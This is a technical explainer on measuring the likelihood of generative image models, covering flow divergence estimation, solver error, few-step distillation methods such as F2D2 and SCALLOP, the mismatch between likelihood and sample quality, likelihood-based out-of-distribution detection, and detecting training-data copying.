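The divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ is the sum of $\partial v_i/\partial x_i$ over all dimensions. It is the rate at which the flow expands a small volume around the point, and expansion thins out the probability inside. To score a held-out image $x$, the solver runs backwards from $x$ to its noise $x_0$ and adds up the divergence:

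$$\log p_1(x)=\log p_0(x_0)-\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

This is the continuous version of the log-determinant in Real NVP, but $v$ can be any smooth network.

A diffusion model also has such a flow. Its network estimates the score $s(x,t)$, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. If the noising process has drift $f$ and noise strength $g$, the flow's velocity is $f-\tfrac12 g^2 s$, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains. The same network can therefore generate images with fresh noise at every step or with only the initial noise.

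Some generators work on the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) solves the equations above for such codes. This gives a density for the code, but a likelihood for the data also requires a decoder distribution and an average over codes, as in a VAE.

### Estimating the divergence

The exact divergence takes about one derivative pass per dimension, or 3,072 passes per step for a CIFAR-10 image. Hutchinson's estimator needs only one. It draws a random vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes $\epsilon^\top J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $v$. The expected value of $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so

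$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^\top J\epsilon]=\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\epsilon_j]=\sum_i J_{ii}=\nabla\cdot v.$$

This estimate is unbiased for the *log*-likelihood, whereas AIS is unbiased for the likelihood itself. The errors in this estimate are therefore positive or negative and average out over a test set, but a single result is not a lower bound.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the estimator's noise negligible in practice. *FORT* (Rehman, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found the estimator too noisy for importance sampling even in the simplest settings. Both can be right, because importance sampling exponentiates the log-density, which amplifies the noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 nats in the log-weights reduces the effective number of samples by a factor of about 8,000.

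Likelihood estimates for individual images are also noisy. Ai and colleagues report a variance of about 1.8 million for the estimator at each time step, or a standard deviation of about 1,340 nats. Solvers usually keep the same $\epsilon$ for a whole run, so the errors may not cancel between steps. If an error of that size persisted along the whole path, it would shift the estimate for one CIFAR-10 image by 0.63 bits per dimension, but the average over 10,000 images by only 0.006. *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces* (2025) measured a typical error of 11% of the average negative log-likelihood with one random vector. Using more vectors reduces the noise, and *StAD* (2026) describes Hutch++, an alternative that uses extra matrix–vector products to estimate the trace more efficiently.

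### Errors from the solver

Coarse time steps cause larger errors because they bias the average. Ai and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 that scored 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps. With a few Euler steps, which hold the velocity and divergence constant over each interval, the same model got negative scores, which are impossible for dequantised 8-bit images: −9.93 with 8 steps, −24.01 with 4, −52.85 with 2 and −111.19 with 1.

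These errors roughly double each time the step length doubles, as we would expect if nearly all the error came from the step that starts at the image. The flow contracts sharply there as it maps noise onto a thin set of images. A long step applies that rate of contraction to its whole interval, even though the flow contracts much more slowly over most of it.

The error also depends on whether the likelihood is computed from data to noise or from noise to data. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) compares the probability of the same weather state under two versions of a model, computing both from data to noise with identical steps. Errors shared by the two calculations can then partly cancel, as in a paired comparison of test scores.

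### Why the two routes score different distributions

The noisy sampler and the deterministic flow produce the same distribution only if the score network is perfect. The variational bound applies to the noisy sampler, and the divergence formula to the flow.

Let the data follow $N(0,1)$, and let the noising process be $dy=-\tfrac12y\,dt+dW$ for five units of time, where $dW$ is random noise. This process leaves $N(0,1)$ unchanged, so the true score is always $-y$. Suppose the network outputs $-1.1y$ instead. The noisy sampler then produces a Gaussian with variance 0.834, because each injection of fresh noise partly repairs earlier errors. The flow has no such correction, and its variance shrinks to 0.607. The table gives expected held-out log-likelihoods in nats:

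| Error in the score | Bound for the noisy sampler | Exact value for the noisy sampler | Exact value for the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.419 | −1.419 | −1.419 |
| 10% too large throughout | −1.444 | −1.428 | −1.493 |
| 10% too large in the noisier half, 10% too small in the other | −1.444 | −1.426 | −1.419 |

The bound adds up squared errors, so it is the same for both faulty networks. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the flow, and they cancel completely in the bottom row. Depending on the errors, the bound can be higher or lower than the flow's score for the same network.

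A variational bound can also include a final step that assigns a probability to each integer pixel value, while the flow needs dequantised images. The DDPM++ score quoted earlier came from the flow, and the VDM score came from a variational bound. A table that ranks such scores together should state which method produced each one.

### Fewer steps, no likelihood

Following a flow through hundreds of steps is slow, so newer models learn to take longer steps. A shortcut model is trained so that one long step lands where two steps of half the length would. MeanFlow learns the average velocity over an interval. Inductive moment matching trains the model so that its samples have the same distribution whether they come from a long step or a shorter one. Many of these generators are distilled, which means a fast network learns to imitate a slow one.

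The fast network is an ordinary function from noise to images. Its noise usually has as many dimensions as the image, so it can have a density, unlike a typical GAN. But if it folds space, several noise inputs lead to the same image, and its density there is a sum over all of them:

$$p(x)=\sum_{z:\,G(z)=x}\frac{p_0(z)}{|\det J_G(z)|}.$$

Nobody has a practical way to find every such $z$ for an image network. One can recover a velocity from the fast model by running it with very short steps, and then integrate the divergence as before. This takes as long as it did before distillation, and it gives the likelihood under the many-step flow instead of under the generator that produces images in one step.

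In practice, then, these models are in the same position as GANs. So is the one-step generator in *ROMS-IMLE* (Vashist and Li, 2026), which was trained without a flow. Its training moves the nearest generated sample towards each real image. This method is called implicit maximum likelihood estimation, although it doesn't compute a likelihood. Vashist and Li evaluated the generator by FID, scoring 2.56 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and by precision (how many generated images look like real ones) and recall (how much of the real variety the model covers).

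### A checkerboard with the wrong densities

Rehman, Davis and colleagues used points from a two-dimensional checkerboard, whose true density is known, to test whether fast generators have usable likelihoods. They treated each generator as if it were invertible and computed its density with the change-of-variables formula. They then weighted each generated sample by the true density divided by the computed one. If the likelihoods are correct and the samples cover the whole board, the reweighted samples should reproduce the checkerboard even if the original samples didn't quite match it.

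The shortcut model's samples were imperfect, and reweighting could not correct them. Inductive moment matching produced better samples, and reweighting improved them, but visible errors remained. Rehman and colleagues got an almost perfect result when they used an invertible network for moment matching. They judged the results from histograms, so the test shows that the likelihoods were wrong but not by how much.

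This is partly because the theory guarantees an invertible map only once training has converged, and partly because a network's outputs can converge while its derivatives, on which the likelihood depends, do not. Rehman and colleagues illustrate this second problem with $f_m(x)=x+\tfrac1m\sin(mx)$. As $m$ grows, the output approaches $x$, but the derivative $1+\cos(mx)$ keeps oscillating between 0 and 2.

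The effect on the likelihood does not shrink as $m$ grows. Suppose the noise already has the right distribution, so the ideal map is the identity, and apply $f_m$ to every dimension with $m large enough that no viewer could see the difference in the samples. The average of $\log(1+\cos\theta)$ over a full cycle is $-\log 2$, so the log-likelihood of the model's own samples rises by 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, per dimension. The log-likelihood of held-out data falls by $1-\log 2=0.31$ nats per dimension, or about 940 nats for a CIFAR-10 image.

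Making the network invertible is hard beyond toy data. Rehman and colleagues tried moment matching on MNIST with two invertible architectures and a third whose slope they limited to guarantee an inverse, but none generated satisfactory digits in one step. *FALCON* (Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) instead penalised an ordinary few-step network whenever a jump forwards and back failed to return to its starting point. This penalty encourages invertibility but does not guarantee it, and computing the likelihood still requires a full Jacobian, which takes about one network evaluation per dimension for each step. That is practical for small molecules, and the method was a hundred times faster than a continuous flow of equal performance.

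### Predicting the change in log-density

Ai and colleagues avoid the Jacobian with fast flow joint distillation (F2D2). They give a few-step network an extra output, $D(x,t,s)$, which predicts the average of $-\nabla\cdot v$ along the path from time $t$ to time $s$. Multiplying it by $s-t$ gives the change in log-density over the whole jump. Two training losses teach the network this output:

- For jumps of zero length, $D(x,t,t)$ must match minus the divergence of the velocity, which Hutchinson's estimator supplies. In the most accurate version, the velocity comes from a slow teacher model.
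- For longer jumps in the shortcut version, $D$ must equal the mean of its values over the two half-jumps.

The extra output shares most of its network with the sampler, and adding it to a trained CIFAR-10 model took about five hours on eight GPUs. Scoring an image then takes one to eight steps instead of 1,024. The shortcut and MeanFlow versions were trained only to jump from noise towards data, so Ai and colleagues approximate a backward jump by reversing the sign of a forward one.

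The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in bits per dimension. The target is the teacher's 3.12, so a lower score is not better. The error rows give the average absolute difference from the teacher's score for the same image.

| Model | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled shortcut model, no extra output | −11.42 | −26.82 | −57.72 | −119.42 |
| Distilled shortcut model with F2D2 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
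| Its error per image | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.69 |
| MeanFlow with F2D2 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 |
| Its error per image | 0.80 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.60 |

F2D2 turns absurd values into plausible ones, but the exact match at eight steps is less impressive because Ai and colleagues stopped training when the average reached the calibrated value. They warn that further training can make the estimates worse. The eight-step average also ranged from 1.47 to 3.12 depending on the weight of the likelihood losses.

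The error per image is more informative. At eight steps it is 0.41 bits per dimension, or about 870 nats, which is larger than the 0.36-bit gap between Glow and DDPM++ on the same dataset. Some of this error may be random noise in the teacher's own scores. The one-step value of 1.62 would be better than every CIFAR-10 result mentioned so far by more than a bit, so it must be wrong.

### Likelihood flow maps without the random estimate

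OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps*, use the term likelihood flow map for a network that returns both the jump and the change in log-density. Their method, SCALLOP, replaces Hutchinson's estimator with a training target that needs no derivatives of the velocity network:

$$\frac{D_{\text{dim}}-x_0\cdot\big(v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big)}{1-t},$$

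where $D_{\text{dim}}$ is the number of dimensions. For a perfectly learned velocity, the average of this target over all pairs of noise and image that could have produced $x_t$ is exactly $-\nabla\cdot v$. A dataset with only one image gives a quick check. The velocity then always equals $x_1-x_0$, and the target reduces to $D_{\text{dim}}/(1-t)$, the rate at which the flow contracts towards that image. SCALLOP also predicts each dimension's contribution separately and adds them up, which gives the network more to learn from than a single number.

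OuYang and colleagues compared the two methods on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, where the teacher scored 1.75 bits per dimension with 1,024 Euler steps:

| Steps | F2D2 average | F2D2 error per image | SCALLOP average | SCALLOP error per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 1.69 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.68 | 0.10 |

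With four steps, F2D2's and SCALLOP's averages both match the teacher's, but F2D2's error on individual images is twice SCALLOP's. Even SCALLOP's error of 0.12 bits per dimension is about 1,000 nats per face. The 1,024-step reference may not be much more accurate than that. The teacher's Euler error on these faces was 8.6 bits per dimension with 8 steps, and if it kept halving each time the number of steps doubled, it would still be about 0.07 at 1,024.

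### Is a learned likelihood an independent test?

Every model supplies its own likelihood, but the logarithmic score is proper only for normalised densities. An exact flow's score can be trusted because its density integrates to one, so the flow can raise its density in one place only by lowering it elsewhere. OuYang and colleagues point out that their estimated density, which is a learned output, need not integrate to one. If that output were too high by 0.1 bits per dimension everywhere, every CIFAR-10 image, including held-out ones, would gain 213 nats without the model being any better.

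A perfectly trained output can also give the density of the wrong distribution. OuYang and colleagues prove that an ideal SCALLOP output, followed along the path of an imperfect teacher, returns the density of the data, not that of the teacher's samples. In the Gaussian example above, such an output would give the flow −1.419 nats, the best possible score, when its true score is −1.493. The better the output, the less the held-out score would reflect the generator's faults. F2D2's target is the divergence of the teacher's own velocity, so its ideal output returns the teacher's density. But the pictures come from the distilled network, whose jumps may not land exactly where the teacher's path ends.

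For molecules, a model's likelihoods can be checked against physics, which gives the true density up to a constant. OuYang and colleagues reweighted samples of a peptide with 189 coordinates and measured the effective sample size, the share of samples that effectively remain after reweighting. It was 3.3% for F2D2, 4.2% for SCALLOP and 7.7% for the better version of FALCON, which computes the determinant. This measure depends on both the accuracy of the likelihoods and the quality of the samples, but adding a constant to a model's log-densities does not improve it.

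Photographs have no known density, so the best available test is to run the slow calculation on some of the same held-out images and report the error for each one. This shows whether the shortcut agrees with the teacher. Ai and colleagues also use the predicted likelihood to improve samples, by adjusting the starting noise to raise it. With this adjustment, a two-step MeanFlow model achieved a lower FID than a flow-matching model with 1,024 steps. The prediction therefore seems useful for generating images, but a high predicted likelihood is no longer evidence of quality in samples that were adjusted to raise it.

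## Does a better likelihood mean better samples or better predictions?

A model can have an excellent held-out likelihood and still generate almost nothing but noise. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture, an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be a very good density model of images and $q$ a model of pure noise. A new model draws 1% of its samples from $p$ and 99% from $q$. Because $q(x)$ cannot be negative,

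$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\;\ge\;\log\left[0.01\,p(x)\right]=\log p(x)-\log 100.$$

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most 4.61 nats below that of $p$ on any image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, roughly a twentieth of what Flow++ gained from extra dequantisation samples at test time. A compressor based on the mixture needs at most 6.6 more bits per image than one based on $p$, enough to signal that the code for $p$ follows.

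This penalty does not depend on the dimension of the data, while the differences in log-likelihood between image models grow with it. A loss of 4.61 nats would stand out in one dimension, where the Gaussian that was too narrow by a factor of two lost only 0.81. It would go unnoticed on images, where models often differ by hundreds or thousands of nats.

Good samples do not imply a good likelihood either. The lookup table of training images and the adversarially trained flows of 2017 are both examples. If $q$ copied training images instead of generating noise, the same bound would hold and nearly every sample would look real.

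### What the mixture can still do

Theis and colleagues do not conclude that likelihood is useless. The mixture generates noise when it starts from nothing, but many applications start from data. In inpainting, the model sees part of an image and predicts the missing pixels. In classification, it sees the whole image and predicts a label. Write $x$ for what the model sees and $y$ for what it must predict. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's prediction is

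$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)}=\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99\right),$$

where $\operatorname{sigmoid}(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The weight on $p$ starts at 0.01, but the observed data raise it.

Suppose $p$ uses 3 bits per dimension on real images and the noise model uses 8. Each observed colour value then favours $p$ by 5 bits, or 3.47 nats, on average, while $\ln 99$ is only 4.6. If this advantage were spread evenly over the image, the three colour values of a single pixel would raise $\alpha$ to 0.997. The first few pixels are harder to predict than later ones, so in practice this would take somewhat more than one pixel, but half an image gives $p$ a lead of more than 5,000 nats. The mixture then fills in the other half just as $p$ would.

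This reply depends on how much input the model receives. If the input is only a class label, and both components assign every label the same probability, $\alpha$ stays at 0.01 and the mixture still produces noise 99% of the time. The same model could therefore be acceptable for repairing damaged photographs but a poor choice for generating pictures from a label.

The argument also doesn't prove that a model with a higher likelihood is a better classifier. Theis and colleagues give one reason to care about likelihood as semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier when only some images have labels, but they add that this approach can fail when the model does not match the data. With ten equally common classes, knowing the label can raise the log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats per image. A model could gain hundreds of nats by modelling textures better while getting worse at telling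 cats from dogs.

### Why likelihood tolerates bad samples

Because the KL divergence averages over real data, junk samples lower a model's log-likelihood very little. If a share $j$ of a model's samples is junk and the rest follow the data distribution exactly, its expected log-likelihood is at most $-\log(1-j)$ nats below the best possible. This bound is 0.1 nats for 10% junk and 0.7 nats for 50%. But if a model gives zero density to a kind of image that makes up 10% of the data, its expected log-likelihood is minus infinity.

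This is why maximum likelihood fits a wide Gaussian to clustered data. Suppose the data come from two equally common clusters, $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian is $N(0,10)$, with an expected score of −2.57 nats. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the data lie. $N(3,1)$ produces only plausible samples but scores −10.42 nats, because it assigns almost no probability to the other cluster.

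Which fault matters more depends on the application. Theis and colleagues note that compression requires a model to assign enough probability to every plausible image, while some kinds of image reconstruction require only one plausible example.

### Fine detail dominates the score

At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 9,200 bits to encode. Naming one of the ten classes takes 3.3 bits. A model that encoded every colour value 1% more compactly would save 92 bits per image, which is 28 times the number needed for the label, and no viewer would see the difference.

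In diffusion models we can see which noise levels these bits come from. The likelihood bound in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* sums the squared errors the network makes in predicting the noise, with equal weight for every halving of the noise variance. The errors are small at high noise levels, where nearly everything in the picture is noise, and larger at low noise levels, where the network has to separate faint noise from real texture, which is difficult in every pixel. At these low levels, each halving of the variance can add as much as half a bit per dimension to the code length. Training for good pictures usually gives them less weight than training for likelihood does.

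### Likelihood against FID

Published results show this conflict. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* lists bits per dimension and FID for 12 diffusion and flow models on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.65, so models with better likelihoods tended to have worse FIDs. For example, MuLAN has 2.55 bits per dimension and an FID of 17.62, while a score-based model with 3.44 bits per dimension has an FID of 2.37.

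These models differ in architecture, training time and method of computing the likelihood, so the correlation alone doesn't show that training for likelihood makes the images worse. Two entries for W-PCDM, a diffusion model that works in stages, allow a closer comparison because they differ mainly, as listed, in how training weights the noise levels. With weights chosen for likelihood, the model reached 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23. With weights chosen for image quality, the FID improved to 2.42, but the likelihood worsened to 10.31 bits per dimension, above the uniform model's 8.

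In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) located the conflict between likelihood and image quality by combining two trained diffusion models without retraining either. EDM, which makes good pictures, removes the noise down to a chosen level, and VDM, which has a good likelihood, removes the rest. The combination is still a single flow with a proper density, so its likelihood can be computed with the usual divergence formula. They measured FID on 50,000 generated images.

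The noise levels in this table assume that pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models:

| VDM takes over when the noise falls to | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.25 grey levels | 3.09 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 grey levels | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 1.5 grey levels | 2.69 | 2.03 |
| 4.5 grey levels | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 14 grey levels | 2.62 | 2.14 |
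| 41 grey levels | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 124 grey levels | 2.63 | 4.75 |
| Always (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Replacing EDM with the other model only where the noise is below 4.5 grey levels improves the likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or about 1,200 nats per image, and leaves the FID unchanged. Also replacing it at all higher noise levels barely changes the likelihood but more than quadruples the FID. Nearly all of the difference in likelihood between these two models therefore comes from barely visible detail, which does not account for their difference in FID.

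On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the best combination matched VDM's 3.72 bits per dimension and had an FID of 6.58, better than both EDM (7.38) and VDM (9.85). Esfandiari and colleagues had to find the best switching point by trial, and it differed between the two datasets, though on CIFAR-10 any switching point between 1.5 and 14 grey levels gives nearly the best likelihood and FID. They tested only small images and models that work directly on pixels.

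Their comparison table also includes a consistency trajectory model that does well on both scores without merging, with 2.43 bits and an FID of 1.87. Its training added a GAN loss and data augmentation. However, its FID is for images made in two steps, while its likelihood comes from integrating the full flow, so the two scores describe different distributions.

### Choosing images by their likelihood

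A related idea is to filter one model's images by likelihood, keeping the most probable ones. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, tested this with ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The FID of this selection was 11.86, slightly worse than the 11.31 ± 0.07 they got by keeping 10,000 at random. Precision and recall did not improve either. The highest-likelihood images were simple ones with clean backgrounds, whether or not the main object looked right.

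Sorting by other criteria did help, so the set did contain bad images. Jazbec and colleagues regenerated each image from the same starting noise with five slightly different versions of the network's last layer. They measured how much the results varied in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Discarding the images that varied most lowered the FID to 10.14. When they measured variation in pixels instead, the method became overly sensitive to backgrounds, much as likelihood is.

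### A better score with a worse inference

Likelihood seems a more natural measure for prediction than for pictures, but here too, whether a better likelihood means better results depends on what one wants to predict or learn. Deshpande and colleagues give several regression examples that are simple enough to check.

In the first, they simulated 100 observations in which $y$ equals $x$ plus noise, and the noise gets stronger as $x$ grows. They fitted a straight line with a Bayesian model that wrongly assumes constant noise with variance 1. The exact posterior for the slope had a 95% interval of [0.63, 1.07]. They then widened an approximate posterior step by step, and each step moved it further from the exact posterior but raised the held-out likelihood on 10,000 test points. The approximation with the highest held-out likelihood had an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an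 analyst who chose it would no longer conclude that $x$ and $y$ are related.

The widening helps because it makes up for the wrong noise assumption. The true noise variance averages about 1.8, but the model assumes 1. Uncertainty about the line adds to the variance of the predictions, and the widest approximation adds about 0.7 on average, which is nearly the missing amount. The predictions therefore improve while inference about the slope gets worse. The exact posterior is also too confident because the model is wrong, but only slightly. A standard error for the slope that allows for the uneven noise would be about 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the exact posterior and 0.58 for the approximation that scored best.

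The second example involves a choice people make in practice, the optimiser's learning rate in SWAG. This standard method approximates a posterior by fitting a Gaussian to the parameter values the optimiser visits, and its result depends on that rate. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and chose the learning rate by held-out likelihood. The selected rate gave the worst of the five approximations, with an interval of [−4.46, 0.74] for a slope whose exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79].

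Even when the linear model was correctly specified, some approximations had clearly higher held-out likelihoods than the exact posterior when there were only ten observations. With so little data, the exact posterior's predictions are still some distance from the true distribution, and an approximation's errors can happen to bring its predictions closer.

### When likelihood and squared error disagree

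People often report held-out likelihood together with root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between a single best guess and the outcome. Deshpande and colleagues constructed a case in which the two select different models, with so much data that chance plays no part. The outcome is $y=x$ plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They fitted two models to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000:

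| Model | Held-out log-likelihood (nats, higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form of line, Gaussian noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Line forced to start at 0.45, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The second model has the wrong line but the right shape of noise, and the right shape raises its likelihood more than the wrong line lowers it. The difference can be much larger, as in another example with data from a sine wave. One model followed the wave well but had to assume far too much noise, while the other predicted a nearly flat line with a suitably wide band around it. The flat line had the higher held-out likelihood, although its RMSE was 0.737, against 0.355 for the model that followed the wave.

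Both scores are valid in these cases, because the likelihood depends on the whole predicted distribution while RMSE depends only on its mean. Deshpande and colleagues therefore advise analysts to state their goal first and then choose a measure that suits it. They consider held-out likelihood a strong option when the goal is to predict new observations, but inappropriate for comparing approximations to a posterior. For that, they suggest checks such as comparing the approximations with a long run of an established sampling method. If the goal is to estimate a particular quantity, such as a mean, they recommend a scoring rule that targets it, because two distributions can be close in KL divergence and still have very different means and variances.

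### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

A density model can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs because it does not always give them low density. Friedman and Weiss found this failure in GANs with added noise, but it was already known from models with explicit densities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on handwritten digits.

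| Glow trained on | Test images of the same kind (bits per dimension) | Unfamiliar images (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

The house numbers scored about 2,300 nats per image better than held-out images from the model's own training distribution. Histograms showed the whole set shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Images of a single colour scored better still, at 0.589 bits per dimension. An autoregressive model and a VAE showed the same effect. It appeared throughout training, and averaging five separately trained networks did not remove it. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

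Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the log-determinant term in the flow's density, which was higher for SVHN. But a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every image had the same problem. They then approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the average image. Under this approximation, if two datasets have the same average image, the one that varies less around it gets the higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, and SVHN has lower variance in all three colour channels. They tested the explanation by reducing the contrast of the images, which raised the likelihood as predicted. The approximation is crude, and they derived the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result only for the version of Glow with a constant log-determinant.

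A more general explanation needs no approximation. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published earlier. For familiar data $P$, unfamiliar data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

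where $H$ is the entropy. If the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is strongly negative and can outweigh everything else, even for a perfect model. Take a model that fits $N(0,1)$ exactly and show it data from $N(0,0.1^2)$. The familiar data score −1.419 nats on average and the unfamiliar data −0.924, because all the unfamiliar points lie near the peak.

This does not undermine comparisons of models on the same data, because the entropy cancels. The alarm compares scores on different data, so its result depends on both how unfamiliar and how simple the data are. The weight $\alpha$ in the mixture argument avoids this problem because it compares two densities at the same image.

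The identity does not determine which images a given network will favour. That depends partly on the network's design. Kim and Yoon report earlier work on flows with coupling layers, which traced the problem to the architecture and reduced it by changing how the layers split up the image. The effect also depends on the type of data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that it is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) addresses tabular data, where, as its title indicates, the effect is rare.

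### Do the proposed corrections work?

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on the same kind of flow. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value near zero means the method is almost always wrong. In each column heading, the first dataset is the familiar one.

| Score | CIFAR-10 or SVHN | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | CelebA or CIFAR-10 |
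|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.979 | 0.582 |
| Corrected for image complexity | 0.794 | 0.341 | 0.574 |
| Typicality of the latent input | 0.934 | 0.006 | 0.597 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.969 | 0.608 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.087 | 0.183 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.992 | 0.685 |

Every correction helps greatly with house numbers, but three of them do worse than guessing on clothing shown to a model of digits, which is an easy case without correction. None does well on the third pair, where the familiar images are faces. The likelihood ratio subtracts the log-density under a second model, which removes the effect of simplicity only if simplicity affects both models' log-densities in the same way.

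Kim and Yoon's method adds random noise to every test image before scoring it. They measure each image's similarity to the training set with a separate classifier, trained on ImageNet, and add more noise to less similar images. This gives an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three pairs, but the flow contributes little. The classifier's similarity score does at least as well alone, and the method works about equally well when the flow is given only the noise. Kim and Yoon take the result as evidence that entropy, not content, drives the likelihood, and don't claim to beat the similarity score.

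A simpler experiment of theirs supports this more directly. They added the same noise to every house number and left the CIFAR-10 images alone. At a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, the house numbers were still legible, but the flow's likelihood went from almost always wrong to almost always right.

Better density models do not solve the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained Real NVP flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and found no strong link between a model's quality and its ability to recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. In a simple Gaussian example, detection steadily improved as the density model got worse. A diffusion model based on Transformers could also fail badly. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still described the effect as a limit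 on likelihood-based detection. It attributed a shared weakness of the corrections to their use of one or a few numbers per image, and proposed comparing whole batches of images by the likelihoods computed at many points inside the model.

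## Can held-out likelihood detect a model that copies its training data?

A model that only copies its training data gets a terrible held-out likelihood, but one that copies 99% of the time can score almost as well as one that never copies. The score does catch the lookup table described earlier. With $N$ stored training images $x_n$, its density is

$$q(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I\right).$$

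To generate an image, the model picks a stored one at random and adds noise too faint to see, so every sample looks real. With 10,000 stored MNIST digits and noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon=0.01$, or 2.5 grey levels, a stored digit gets a log-likelihood of about 2,880 nats. Judging by the KDE scores for real digits, a new digit typically differs from the stored ones near it by about 45 grey levels per pixel, so it gets about −118,500 nats.

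Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proved that the $\varepsilon$ with the best expected held-out likelihood also limits copying. A generated sample is, on average, a squared distance of $D\varepsilon^2$ from the training image it came from. The best $\varepsilon$ makes $D\varepsilon^2$ equal to the average squared distance between new real images and the training images near them, so samples are about as far from the training set as new real images are.

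### A good score with 99% copies

A model that draws 99% of its samples from the lookup table and 1% from a good density $p$ has a log-likelihood at most 4.61 nats per image below that of $p$, by the mixture argument of Theis and colleagues. If the model copied 99.9% of the time, the gap would be at most 6.9 nats.

Comparing training and held-out log-likelihoods exposes this mixture if it copies the whole training set. Suppose $p$ gives every MNIST digit 1,000 nats, the lookup table holds all 50,000 training digits, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ again. The mixture then gives training digits about 2,880 nats and new digits about 995.

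But comparing the average training and held-out scores also fails if the table holds only ten training digits. Those ten score about 2,890 nats each, while the other 49,990 training digits score 995, the same as held-out digits. The average training score is therefore only 0.38 nats above the held-out score, although 99% of the samples are copies of ten images.

### Why nearest neighbours do not settle the matter

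Papers often show generated images next to their nearest neighbours in the training set as evidence that the model hasn't copied. Theis and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and looked for each shifted image's nearest neighbour among the originals. The shifted images looked almost the same, but a shift of only two pixels could change the nearest neighbour.

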